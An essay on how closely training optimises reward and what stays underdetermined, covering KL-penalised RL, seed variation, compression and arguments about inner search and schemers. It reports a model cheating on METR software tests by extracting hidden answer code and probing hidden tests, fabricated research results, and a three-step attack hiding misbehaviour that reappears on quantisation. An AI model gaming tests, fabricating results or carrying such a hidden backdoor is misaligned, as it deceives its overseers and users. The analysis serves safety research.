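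Carlsmith uses evolution to make a different point, that an optimisation process can fall far short of the maximum. Humans could pass on their genes much more successfully than they do. Many people could also get more pleasure than they do, and would refuse a machine that supplied it directly. He adds that much longer selection might produce creatures that pursue genetic fitness more actively.

A forum post, *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn*, defines slack differently, as the room a learning process has before an outer process corrects it. A brain learns throughout its life, but natural selection responds only to whether its owner reproduced. The post uses this definition to clarify a dispute about the "sharp left turn", the AI researcher Nate Soares's term for a point at which an AI system's abilities extend to many new areas but its good behaviour does not. Soares takes human evolution as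 a precedent. Quentin Pope objects that early animals lost nearly everything they had learned when they died, and that human abilities grew quickly because culture let people pass on what they learned. He argues that training a neural network is more like one continuous lifetime, so there is no similar loss of learning to fix. Steven Byrnes replaces evolution in the analogy with a designer who sets up humanity and then leaves for 100,000 years, so what matters is how long learning goes unsupervised. Jan Kulveit points out that nobody agrees on which part of culture caused the change.

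A system can have little slack under one definition and a lot under the other. A chatbot scored on every reply has little slack in the forum post's sense, but if its training also penalises changes in behaviour, it can still earn far less reward than the maximum. The evolution analogy shows that large gaps are possible, but it doesn't help estimate the gap in a language model, because natural selection and gradient descent work too differently. Looking at what reinforcement learning maximises is a better way to estimate it.

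### What a reward difference of 0.01 is worth

A common objective in reinforcement learning for language models is

expected reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

Here β sets the price of moving away from the starting model's probabilities. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain which model maximises this. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one response to another can't help, so the quantity

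reward − β × log(new probability / old probability)

has to be the same for every response. For two responses whose rewards differ by Δ, it follows that

new odds = old odds × exp(Δ/β)

where the odds are those of the better response against the worse one. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as evidence. The formula is the same whether the reward comes from human preferences or from an automatic check of correctness, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes.

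Suppose a model starts out equally likely to give either of two responses, and one earns 0.01 more than the other.

| β | Factor for Δ = 0.01 | Final probability of the better response | Average reward left unclaimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 73% | 0.003 |
| 0.001 | 22,000 | 99.995% | 0.0000005 |

At β = 0.1, the optimal policy barely favors the better response, while at β = 0.001 it almost never produces the worse one. Only the ratio of the reward difference Δ to β matters, so multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten.

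The starting odds also matter. If the better response started at one in a million, a factor of 22,000 would raise it to only about 2%. This dependence on the starting model bears on Carlsmith's preference for less slack. A high β keeps the model's behaviour close to the starting model's rather than making it arbitrary, so someone who knows the starting model well could predict a high-slack model quite accurately. A low β makes the model predictable only to someone who knows exactly what the reward favours, including the grader's mistakes.

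Developers of reasoning models now often choose very low values of β. *AGPO* (2026) compared 0, 0.0005 and 0.001 on maths problems and got the best first-attempt accuracy with 0, though the differences were around one percentage point. *iGRPO* (2026) also sets β to zero, because small penalties brought only marginal gains. Without a penalty, the optimum puts all probability on the highest-scoring responses, so the formula, taken literally, implies that these models should have almost no reward slack.

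### What the formula leaves out

The formula describes the best possible result, which training may never reach. One obstacle is exploration, since reinforcement learning can strengthen only the responses a model produces. In one experiment by the AI company Thinking Machines, a model attempted each maths problem 32 times. A response with a probability of one in a million would appear in about one of every 31,000 such sets of attempts. Strict training can make this worse, as with the eyeless animals. If a better strategy has three steps and the first step alone slightly lowers the reward, training may eliminate that step before the model tries all three.

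Small differences are also hard to detect. With pass-or-fail grading, Δ is 0.01 if one habit passes 51% of the time and another 50%. That difference reaches twice its standard error at about 20,000 samples of each habit, although the samples can come from many problems if the same habit matters in all of them. According to *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the number of samples needed for unpenalised reinforcement learning is known to grow with 1/ε², where ε is the accepted shortfall in reward. Reducing the shortfall from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore takes roughly 100 times as many samples.

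The training algorithm can also weaken or amplify a reward difference. GRPO, the dominant method for training reasoning models, samples a group of responses to each problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and usually divides by the group's standard deviation. If all the responses pass, the model learns nothing from that group. When a model passes a problem 99% of the time, this happens in 92% of groups of eight. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, resamples problems to avoid such groups. With finer grading, dividing by the standard deviation can make GRPO weight small differences much more heavily than the objective does. A group with rewards of 1.00 and 0.99 produces the same update as one with rewards of 1 and 0.

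Stopping training early also leaves slack. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with ending training once the model has moved a certain distance. A short run with no penalty (β = 0) may therefore fall as far short of the maximum reward as a longer run with one.

Lowering β can even reduce performance. *Where to Look* (2026) trained a model to move to a target viewpoint. Its success rate was 24.8% before reinforcement learning, 15.0% after training with β = 0.05 and 9.4% with β = 0.01. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), removing the penalty made GRPO's errors increase during training when the reward came only at the end of a task. That penalty was for moving away from a recent copy of the model rather than a fixed starting model. The formula can't show these effects because it doesn't include the training process.

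The formula also assumes that the probability of each response can be adjusted separately, but a network uses the same weights for all of them. If many correct answers earn the same reward, the formula's optimum keeps their relative odds from the starting model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a real network with a small β tends instead to collapse onto fewer and fewer correct answers, because that is easier to represent. Such a model would have hardly any reward slack but would have lost most of its variety.

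These obstacles support Carlsmith's guess that pre-training, which gives feedback on every token, has less slack than reinforcement learning. Even if a reinforcement learning objective has no slack at its optimum, a training run may not get enough information to reach that optimum.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score through a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task as intended. It is the most obvious evidence that training presses hard for reward, because a model that does this gets reward its developers never meant to offer.

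When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup (METR, 2026). METR defined cheating as raising the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task didn't allow. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put exploits into intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

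The cheating made it almost impossible to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

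METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement, but their range shows how much a score can depend on cheating. If a training environment had similar flaws, an honest model would earn much less reward there than one that cheated. OpenAI also acknowledges cheating and fabricated research results in its documentation for the model, according to R&D World.

This evidence is indirect because METR observed the cheating in tests, not in training. METR also says that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. The cheating is what one would expect if training had rewarded similar exploits, but the tests can't confirm that it did.

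The size of the reward also matters. An exploit that turns a fail into a pass gains a whole point. With Δ = 1, the formula gives a factor of 22,000 even at β = 0.1, where a difference of 0.01 hardly mattered. Reward hacking therefore shows that training can find large, unintended rewards, but not that it also gains the last hundredth of a point. Some of Carlsmith's arguments depend on differences that small.

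### Overlong reasoning

A reasoning model that solves 2 plus 3 thirteen times uses more compute than it needs, but the repetition lowers its reward only if the reward also penalizes length. Without that penalty, the extra solutions are compute slack but not reward slack.

*Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) provides data for comparing the two situations. It tests ordinary GRPO and two variants that also reward efficiency, GRPO-O1 and SA-GRPO, each with and without the KL penalty, and reports average accuracy and response length over five benchmarks.

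| Method | Accuracy, with penalty | Length, with penalty | Accuracy, no penalty | Length, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 53.4% | 763 | 54.0% | 779 |
| GRPO-O1 | 52.6% | 572 | 52.8% | 634 |
| SA-GRPO | 54.1% | 602 | 53.3% | 560 |

With the KL penalty in place, rewarding efficiency shortened responses by 21% to 25% and changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. Much of the extra length had evidently remained because the reward did not penalize it. ThinkPrune's token budget shortened a different model's responses even more, so reductions of more than a quarter are probably possible.

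Removing the KL penalty did not clearly help the models earn more of the combined reward for accuracy and brevity, although it should have. GRPO-O1's outputs became slightly more accurate but 11% longer, while SA-GRPO's became 7% shorter but slightly less accurate. The penalty was apparently not the main obstacle to these models reaching their maximum reward.

The training pressure itself may cause some overlong reasoning. *BFS-PO* (2026) explains that GRPO divides each response's contribution to the objective by the response's length. If a wrong answer has a total penalty of 1, the penalty per token is 0.01 for a 100-token answer but only 0.001 for a 1,000-token answer, so training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. DAPO changes the division to remove this bias, but that doesn't necessarily make responses shorter. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO,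 and DAPO* (2025), DAPO consistently produced longer responses than GRPO, and the longer responses were not necessarily more accurate.

Long reasoning is therefore weak evidence that models earn less reward than they could. Measuring reward slack here would require knowing the shortest reasoning that preserves a model's accuracy, then comparing the reward the model would earn with that reasoning to the reward it earns after training with a length penalty.

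### Why small updates don't show weak pressure

Reinforcement learning seems to change surprisingly few of a model's weights. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public models before and after reinforcement learning and found that only about 5% to 30% of the weights had changed. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% of the weights were unchanged after more than 8,000 training steps. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The small share of changed weights may not mean that reinforcement learning presses only lightly for reward.

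Part of the effect comes from rounding. These models store their weights in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of the weights had a non-zero slope at each step, yet about 99% of the stored values stayed the same from one step to the next. A stored weight changes only when it moves by roughly 1/256 of its size. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.00008, while a typical training step is 0.000003, so the stored value would change only after about 26 steps in the same direction. The trainer keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which these small steps add up.

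In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with a test adapted to BF16 and found that between 36% and 92% of the weights were unchanged. When they raised the learning rate, most of this apparent sparsity disappeared. They don't think rounding explains everything, because separate runs from the same starting model tended to change the same regions of the network.

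The share of weights left unchanged also hardly depends on the strength of the penalty. Mukherjee and colleagues trained one model with the usual restraints (a KL penalty and a cap on the size of each update) and one without. The unchanged share was 69.8% with them and 68.8% without. It depends mostly on how far the training text is from what the model would have written itself. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left about 90% of the weights unchanged, while a preference-training method left only about 7% unchanged when the text was unfamiliar to the model.

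A very small update can also change behaviour a great deal. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to adjust 13 numbers in a model with 7.6 billion parameters. Each number controls a fixed pattern of changes across large weight matrices, so together they can alter far more than 13 weights. Accuracy on school maths rose from 76% to 91%. Another comparison in the paper puts the untrained model at 88.2% on the same test, so some of that gain may come from prompting or grading. The rise in the average over six maths tests, from 40.3% to 50.1%, is more convincing. Training the whole model raised that average to 55.2%.

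Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* explains why so few parameters can be enough. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to each weight matrix. In the company's reinforcement learning experiments on maths, even the smallest version, with about 3 million trainable parameters in an 8-billion-parameter model, matched full training. Each pass-or-fail result provides at most one bit, so 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each provide at most 320,000 bits. The smallest version has almost ten times that many parameters.

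The small amount of information limits how finely training can shape a model, but not how strongly training favours a behaviour it can detect. One bit is enough to distinguish "always check the answer" from "never check the answer", and that choice could affect every response.

Measuring the pressure directly would require looking at the model's behaviour. Developers could add a bonus of 0.01 for a harmless habit the model already shows half the time, such as ending an answer with a particular phrase. They could vary β and the length of training and record how often the model earns the bonus. At the optimum, it should earn the bonus 52.5% of the time with β = 0.1 and almost always with β = 0.001. Any shortfall from those figures would show how much the limits of actual training reduce the pressure.

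## Equally good networks that differ on new inputs

No matter how strongly training optimizes for reward, several different networks may earn the same score, and the one that training produced can't be identified from the score alone. These networks may behave differently on inputs that training didn't cover, so a forecast based only on the score can predict only the behavior they share.

Some of this degeneracy is harmless because it leaves the output the same for every possible input. In the XOR network with a copied neuron, for example, the two copies can split the original neuron's outgoing weight in any proportion. Renumbering a network's neurons doesn't change the output either. Degeneracy matters for forecasting when networks compute different functions that agree on the training data.

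### Same training score, different function

Suppose a model multiplies each of two inputs by its own weight and adds the results, and the two inputs are always equal in training. If the right output for inputs of 1 and 1 is 2, any two weights that add up to 2 fit perfectly.

| Weights | Output for 1 and 1 (seen in training) | Output for 1 and 0 (new) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 |
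| 0 and 2 | 2 | 0 |

In the earlier example of two weights that have to add up to 2, gradient descent moves both by the same amount. Weights that start at zero end at 1 and 1, but weights that start at 0.3 and −0.1 end at 1.2 and 0.8. The random seed, a number that fixes the random choices in training, therefore determines the model's output for inputs of 1 and 0. Tests on data like the training data would not reveal this. A little weight decay would gradually shrink the difference between the weights, so all seeds would lead to nearly the same solution.

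The learning coefficient can't tell harmless degeneracy from the other kind, because it depends only on the loss on training-like data.

In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues at Google named this problem underspecification and showed that it affects realistic systems. They retrained models for tasks such as image classification and medical imaging, changing only the random seed. The models did about equally well on ordinary test data but differed much more on stress tests, such as distorted photographs or eye scans from a type of camera missing from the training data.

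### Recurrent networks trained many times

The most systematic measurements come from Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*. A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. The study covers 3,400 such networks and four tasks from neuroscience:

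- remembering the last signal on each of several channels;
- comparing two pulses separated by a delay;
- producing a wave of a given frequency;
- tracking a position from speed and direction.

For each task, Huang and colleagues trained 50 networks from different random starting weights and stopped each one soon after its error fell below a fixed threshold. They then measured how much the networks differed in behaviour, dynamics and weights. For behaviour, they doubled the length of the trial or the delay and took the standard deviation of the networks' errors. For dynamics, they fitted each network's internal activity with a linear rule that predicts each step from the one before, then compared these rules between networks. For weights, they calculated the distance between two networks' recurrent weight matrices after renumbering the neurons so that the matrices matched as closely as possible.

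They varied four factors, with these results:

| Factor increased | Variation in behaviour | Variation in dynamics | Variation in weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | Falls | Falls | Rises |
| Feature learning | Rises | Falls | Rises |
| Network size | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Regularisation | Falls | Falls | Falls |

Adding channels, lengthening the delay, or asking for the size of a difference as well as its sign made the tasks harder. A harder task leaves fewer ways to solve it, so the networks' dynamics became more alike. But their weights moved further from their random starting points on harder tasks, which is probably why the weights of different networks ended up further apart.

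Some of this variation in weights does not affect what the networks compute. These networks use an activation function that is symmetrical about zero, so reversing the signs of a neuron's bias and of all its incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. The weight measure corrects for renumbered neurons but not for reversed signs.

Feature learning is the extent to which a network changes its internal features during training instead of relying on the random ones it started with. Stronger feature learning made the networks' dynamics more alike on the training task but their behaviour less alike on longer trials. Their average error on those trials also rose, and Huang and colleagues suspect overfitting. Two networks can therefore have similar internal activity on a familiar task and still behave differently on a new one, which makes it harder to predict a network's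 behaviour from its activity.

Larger networks clearly became more consistent only when Huang and colleagues used a special scaling of the network to hold feature learning constant. Without such scaling, making a network wider also tends to weaken feature learning, which can make dynamics less alike. For regularisation, Huang and colleagues used penalties that push weights to zero or favour weight matrices with a simple structure.

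Parameter slack is probably a poor predictor of how much networks will differ. Larger networks have more spare parameters and the penalties leave fewer free to vary, yet increasing network size and applying the penalties both reduced variation at every level.

The behavioural measure is also narrow. It compares only the size of the networks' errors, so it can't distinguish networks that make different mistakes of the same size. It covers only one kind of new input, longer sequences.

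### Language models from different seeds

Language models show a similar contrast between stable scores and unstable details. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained the five smallest Pythia models, with 14 to 410 million parameters, from nine more seeds each, which gave ten models of each size including the originals. The seeds changed the starting weights and how the training documents were shuffled and combined.

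Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was mostly consistent across seeds. To compare individual answers, van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

By the end of training, kappa was about 0.5. If the four answers are equally common, chance agreement is 25%, so at a kappa of 0.5 two models with almost the same score would agree on 62.5% of the questions and disagree on more than a third. Small models get many questions wrong, and some of this disagreement probably comes from unstable guessing rather than a difference in what the models learned.

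Agreement was higher early in training, with a kappa of about 0.7 around step 1,000 of 143,000. Models at that stage may still rely mainly on simple word statistics, which don't depend on the seed.

Even average accuracy was unusual in two of the ten runs with 410 million parameters, which also had spikes in their loss. Someone who had trained only one of those two would have got a misleading idea of what the recipe normally produces.

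Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared probabilities instead of answers, using the average KL divergence between models trained from different seeds. All the models began with nearly uniform predictions, which then converged sharply, diverged sharply, and, except in the smaller models, slowly converged again. This last convergence was faster in larger models. Predictions converged more reliably for frequent words and function words such as "the" than for rare words and content words such as nouns.

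This agrees with the effect of size in recurrent networks and is mildly encouraging for forecasts about large models. But the differences that last longest are in the rarer parts of language, where they are hardest to see in an average over all tokens. The evidence also comes from models far smaller than today's leading ones. The largest models in van der Wal and colleagues' list of repeated runs are ten with 7 billion parameters each, and their intermediate checkpoints are not public.

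Fine-tuning adds further variation. Bui, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned models with five seeds on standard language tests. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the standard deviation in accuracy was about 4.3 percentage points (a variance of 18.22). On QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same, it was about 0.3 points. Bui and colleagues suggest that the stable tasks have larger datasets or simpler distinctions to learn. No seed was best on all tasks, so a developer can't avoid this variation by always using the same seed.

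### What compression changes

Pruning or quantisation also produces a different network with nearly the same average score. Suppose one input in 1,000 is of a rare type, and compression lowers accuracy on that type from 90% to 50%. This lowers overall accuracy by only 0.04 percentage points. In 2019, Hooker and colleagues found that compressing image classifiers barely changed their overall accuracy, but the harm fell disproportionately on a small share of the images, many of them unusual or hard to classify.

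Gains and losses can also cancel out. If a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and quantisation makes it get 50 of those wrong and 50 others right, its score stays the same although 100 answers have switched between right and wrong. Dutta and colleagues called these switches flips in 2024, and found many of them in compressed language models whose accuracy had hardly changed.

Tests under changed conditions can also reveal damage that a standard benchmark misses, as they did for the robot-control model that kept only one language layer.

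Safety-relevant behaviour seems to tolerate moderate rounding of the weights better than pruning. In 2024, Hong and colleagues tested compressed language models on toxic output, privacy and fairness, among other things. The 4-bit models mostly behaved like the originals, but rounding to 3 bits or removing half the weights clearly made them worse. The results are reassuring about 4-bit models on average, but they cover particular models and compression methods, and a good average can also hide changes in individual answers.

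Rounding can also bring out a behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden. Egashira and colleagues demonstrated an attack of this kind in 2024:

1. Train a model to misbehave, for example by writing insecure code.
2. Work out how far each weight can move without changing its rounded value.
3. Retrain the model within those limits until the full-precision version behaves well.

Anyone who then rounds the weights in the expected way gets the misbehaving model back. The attack takes deliberate effort, so it is little evidence of the risk from ordinary rounding. But the digits it uses would count as parameter slack on any test that both versions pass, even though they determine whether the model writes safe code.

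### The Hot Mess study

A single model can also vary from one answer to the next, because language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) used this variation to study how capable models fail. A model that pursues a wrong goal should repeatedly make the same kind of error, while a "hot mess" should make errors that don't serve any goal.

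They divided a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the spread of its answers around that average. Statisticians usually measure both across networks trained from different seeds. Hägele and colleagues measured them in a single trained model by sampling at least 30 answers to each question. They call the variance divided by the total error "error-incoherence". It is 0 if all the error comes from bias and 1 if it all comes from variance.

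One example is a model that always gives either the right answer or one particular wrong answer. The table uses the Brier score, one of the study's three error measures. Here, a wrong answer counts as an error of 2.

| Right answers | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 10% | 1.62 | 0.18 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

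Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, 500 software problems and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Those questions were also harder, so the researchers split the answers to each question at the median length. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy.

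This comparison controls for the difficulty of the question, but it doesn't prove that long reasoning causes inconsistency. On many questions, a short argument may plausibly lead to only one or two of the options, while a long one could lead to any of them. The same pattern would then appear whichever model answered.

In the Qwen3 models, which had up to 32 billion parameters, error-incoherence fell with model size on easy questions, but on the hardest ones it stayed level or rose noisily. Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimiser's steps towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error.

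Averaging several answers reduced the inconsistency. Averaging n answers divides the variance by n and leaves the bias unchanged. Averaging is of little use to an agent whose actions are hard to undo.

Based on these results, Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They make an exception for badly specified rewards, because better training removes other errors but makes a model better at earning the wrong reward. They therefore want more research on reward hacking.

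### Objections to its reading

The study's measure depends on the proportions of bias and variance in a model's error, not on the total amount. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a forum post, RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error comes from inconsistency, but the total is so small that the model could still pursue a harmful goal very effectively. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent.

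In the example in the table above, error-incoherence always equals the share of right answers. If a larger model raises this share from 50% to 90%, it makes a fifth as many errors, but its error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The effect won't be exact in the real tests, because they have more than two possible answers and the study's main measure uses a different formula. The effect also can't by itself explain the finding about long reasoning, because accuracy was lower on the questions with longer reasoning. But it makes a rise in incoherence with model size hard to interpret as growing confusion.

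RobertM also objects that the small transformers in the optimiser experiment made consistent errors because they lacked ability, so the errors are not evidence about wrong goals. In a reply under the post, the research team conceded that some of the writing overstated the implications and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they measured. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues call the result for long tasks their most robust finding and describe the relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent.

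In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) criticise the use of variation as evidence of incoherence, because a perfectly coherent model may vary its answers if a question is ambiguous or if it has no preference between the options. They also report that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend to the one Hägele and colleagues found in the same data.

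For their own test, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short questions with high stakes or clear-cut answers, such as whether it is fine to drive after four beers. They asked each model every question 20 times, and another language model grouped the answers so that no single agent could sincerely hold answers from two different groups. They then calculated an effective number of positions from the group sizes, which is 1 if all the answers are compatible and 2 if they split evenly into two groups.

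The 16 ordinary chat models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, averaged about 1.06 positions per question. A version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned to write insecure code averaged about 2.4, and it gave five incompatible answers when asked who it was. Researchers use such models as stand-ins for misaligned AI. If a stand-in has no stable position, its rate of harmful answers is weak evidence of how a coherent misaligned model would behave. The insecure-code model had also become worse at school maths, so its contradictions may partly reflect lost ability, but other fine-tuned models contradicted themselves without any such loss.

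The low figure for ordinary models doesn't refute the finding about long reasoning. Graham and colleagues asked short questions with reasoning off or low, whereas Hägele and colleagues found the most inconsistency when models reasoned or acted for a long time. Twenty answers are also too few to find rare contradictions reliably. If a model takes a second position 1% of the time, 20 answers will miss it in 82% of cases.

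The Hot Mess study therefore supports the forecast that when models like these fail on a long task, another attempt will often fail differently or succeed, but not the broader forecast that more capable models will be too disorganised to pursue a wrong goal. As Hägele and colleagues acknowledge, their method needs tasks with a known right answer, so it can't measure hidden or open-ended goals.

### Forecasts after a change of seed or precision

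Forecasts of average performance on familiar tasks are the most likely to hold under a new seed. They usually hold after moderate rounding too, although an occasional training run goes wrong. The broad course of learning should also repeat, since the Pythia models learned in similar phases regardless of seed or size.

Predictions about a particular answer, a rare type of input or a much longer task need new tests on the network in question. So do predictions about refusals and other safety-relevant responses after compression. Testing is fairly easy after a change of precision, because developers can compare the compressed version that people will use with the original, answer by answer.

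A change of seed is harder to test because pre-training a large model again costs too much. Developers can repeat fine-tuning, but a handful of runs may not be enough. If a behaviour appears in 10% of runs, a set of ten runs will miss it 35% of the time. Huang and Rajan (2026), summarising the recurrent-network study, recommend larger networks, harder tasks or regularisation to researchers who want their networks to reach a common solution. Harder tasks and regularisation could also reduce the number of runs needed, though nobody has shown that they work the same way in large language models.

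The choice of test inputs matters as much as the number of runs. In the example with two weights, models trained from a thousand different seeds would all output 2 for inputs of 1 and 1, and only an input such as 1 and 0 would show that they differ.

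## Arguments from efficiency to inner search and hidden goals

Two influential arguments about AI risk are based on the idea that efficiency helps predict which of several networks with the same score training will produce. One concludes that training tends to produce inner search, a learned procedure that compares candidate actions or plans before choosing one. The other concludes that training could easily produce a schemer, a model that behaves well in training in order to gain power later. Both rely on assumptions about slack that their supporters seldom state.

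### The compression argument

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective inside the system. The definition depends on the system's internal procedure rather than its behaviour, so a bottle cap is not an optimiser even though it keeps water in a bottle, because the cap's designer did the searching. Gradient descent is an optimiser, and it may produce a network that is also one, which the paper calls a mesa-optimiser. Such a network's objective may differ from the one its developers used in training. For example, it might pursue anything gold when training rewarded only coins.

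Their compression argument has three premises:

1. Good performance on some tasks requires a complex policy, meaning a complicated rule for turning inputs into outputs.
2. Training favours policies with a compact description.
3. A search procedure with an objective is a compact description of a complex policy.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a single long maze. Suppose solving it takes 5,000 left-or-right choices. Listing them takes 5,000 bits. A general path-finding program might be 300 characters long, or 2,400 bits, and it would also solve other mazes. A training method that favors the shortest description could therefore produce a general maze-solver even when trained on only one maze.

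John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, put the conclusion more strongly in a passage that Vendrov (2022) quotes in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*. Wentworth says we can probably rule out a collection of separate computations that each respond to particular situations, because it encodes a policy much less compactly than a search with a simple objective does.

Hubinger and colleagues also argue from the variety of situations a network has to deal with. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. Suppose training supplies P bits in total, and there are N situations that each need a different policy. Building a network that can do x bits of searching by itself uses up f(x) bits of training. The rest of the training has to be divided among all the situations, whereas the network can apply its whole search to the situation it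 is in. Each situation then gets

(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits of optimisation. The table shows the result for P = 10,000 and f(x) = x², a cost chosen only for illustration.

| Situations (N) | Bits per situation without search | Best amount of search (x) | Bits per situation with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 5 | 1,002.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 100 |

Search hardly helps with ten situations, but with 1,000 it is worth devoting the entire training to it. However, the formula leaves out the computation needed to run the search. Hubinger and colleagues mention only in a footnote that limited computation puts a maximum on x. If that maximum were 5, a network facing 1,000 situations would get about 15 bits per situation instead of 100.

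They were cautious about applying these arguments to real training. They expected a penalty on running time to discourage search. They also noted that gradient descent moves in small steps, so it may never reach a search procedure that is useless until most of it is in place.

### Vendrov's reply and the exchange with Wentworth

Vendrov objects that gradient descent doesn't look for short programs. Human programmers look for them because their time usually costs more than the computer's. If running time doesn't matter, the shortest program is often a crude search. Bogosort, for example, sorts a list by shuffling it until it happens to be in order. It takes only a few words to describe, but needs about 3.6 million shuffles on average for a list of ten items.

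A network instead has a fixed amount of computation. Vendrov's example is 50 steps in sequence, with 100 million multiplications and additions in each, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Training adjusts the parameters to give the best approximate answer within these limits. Search uses computation that could have gone into a better direct rule, so it is worth including only if it improves the answer more than that rule would. In the maze with 5,000 choices, a path-finder that advances one junction at a time needs at least 5,000 steps in sequence, far too many for such a network, while a stored list of turns would fit easily.

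Vendrov allows some exceptions. Randomly generated mazes may offer no shortcuts for a direct rule to exploit, so a network might well learn to search them. The objection also doesn't cover control, in which a system compares the current state with a desired one and reacts, as a thermostat does, without weighing alternative plans. Finally, the plan for a brain has to fit into a small genome, so evolution favors short descriptions. Future training methods could introduce a similar bottleneck.

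The strength of this reply depends on compute slack. A search has to displace useful computation if all of a network's layers are busy, but if many are idle, it could run there without displacing anything. Even then, gradient descent would not favor a search unless it lowered the loss.

Wentworth replied that Vendrov's idea of search was too narrow. By his definition, a general search procedure takes any problem or goal from a broad class and returns a plan that does well on it. Checking candidates one by one is the crudest way to do this. A route planner can use straight-line distance to ignore most roads, or divide a long journey into legs and apply the same procedure to each. Wentworth argued that such tricks work for many different goals and reduce the computation that search needs. Breaking a problem into smaller ones also favours a single procedure that accepts any goal over many procedures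 with fixed goals.

Vendrov answered that standard search algorithms still evaluate millions of candidates on realistic problems, while people consider perhaps a few dozen. He therefore wouldn't call human planning very search-like. He also thought Wentworth's definition would include Gauss–Jordan elimination, a method that solves systems of equations without considering any alternatives.

Much of this disagreement is about the word "search". *Searching for Search* (2022), a later forum post, concedes that its meaning is unclear. But Wentworth also makes a substantive point. An efficient planner might fit within resource limits that a crude one would exceed, and a planner that accepts any goal could pursue a wrong goal competently, however few candidates it considers. His reply weakens the objection that search takes too many resources, but it doesn't establish that training favours compact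 policies.

### Short programs and simple functions

Larger language models still predict text better than smaller ones, so the premise that some tasks need complex policies is hardly in dispute. The other premise, that training favours compact policies, is much more doubtful.

Wentworth believes this because of degeneracy. A policy that needs few parameters leaves the others free to vary, so more parameter settings produce that policy. This resembles the notion of simplicity in singular learning theory. But a function can be simple in that sense without having a short program, and functions with short programs can be hard for a network to represent.

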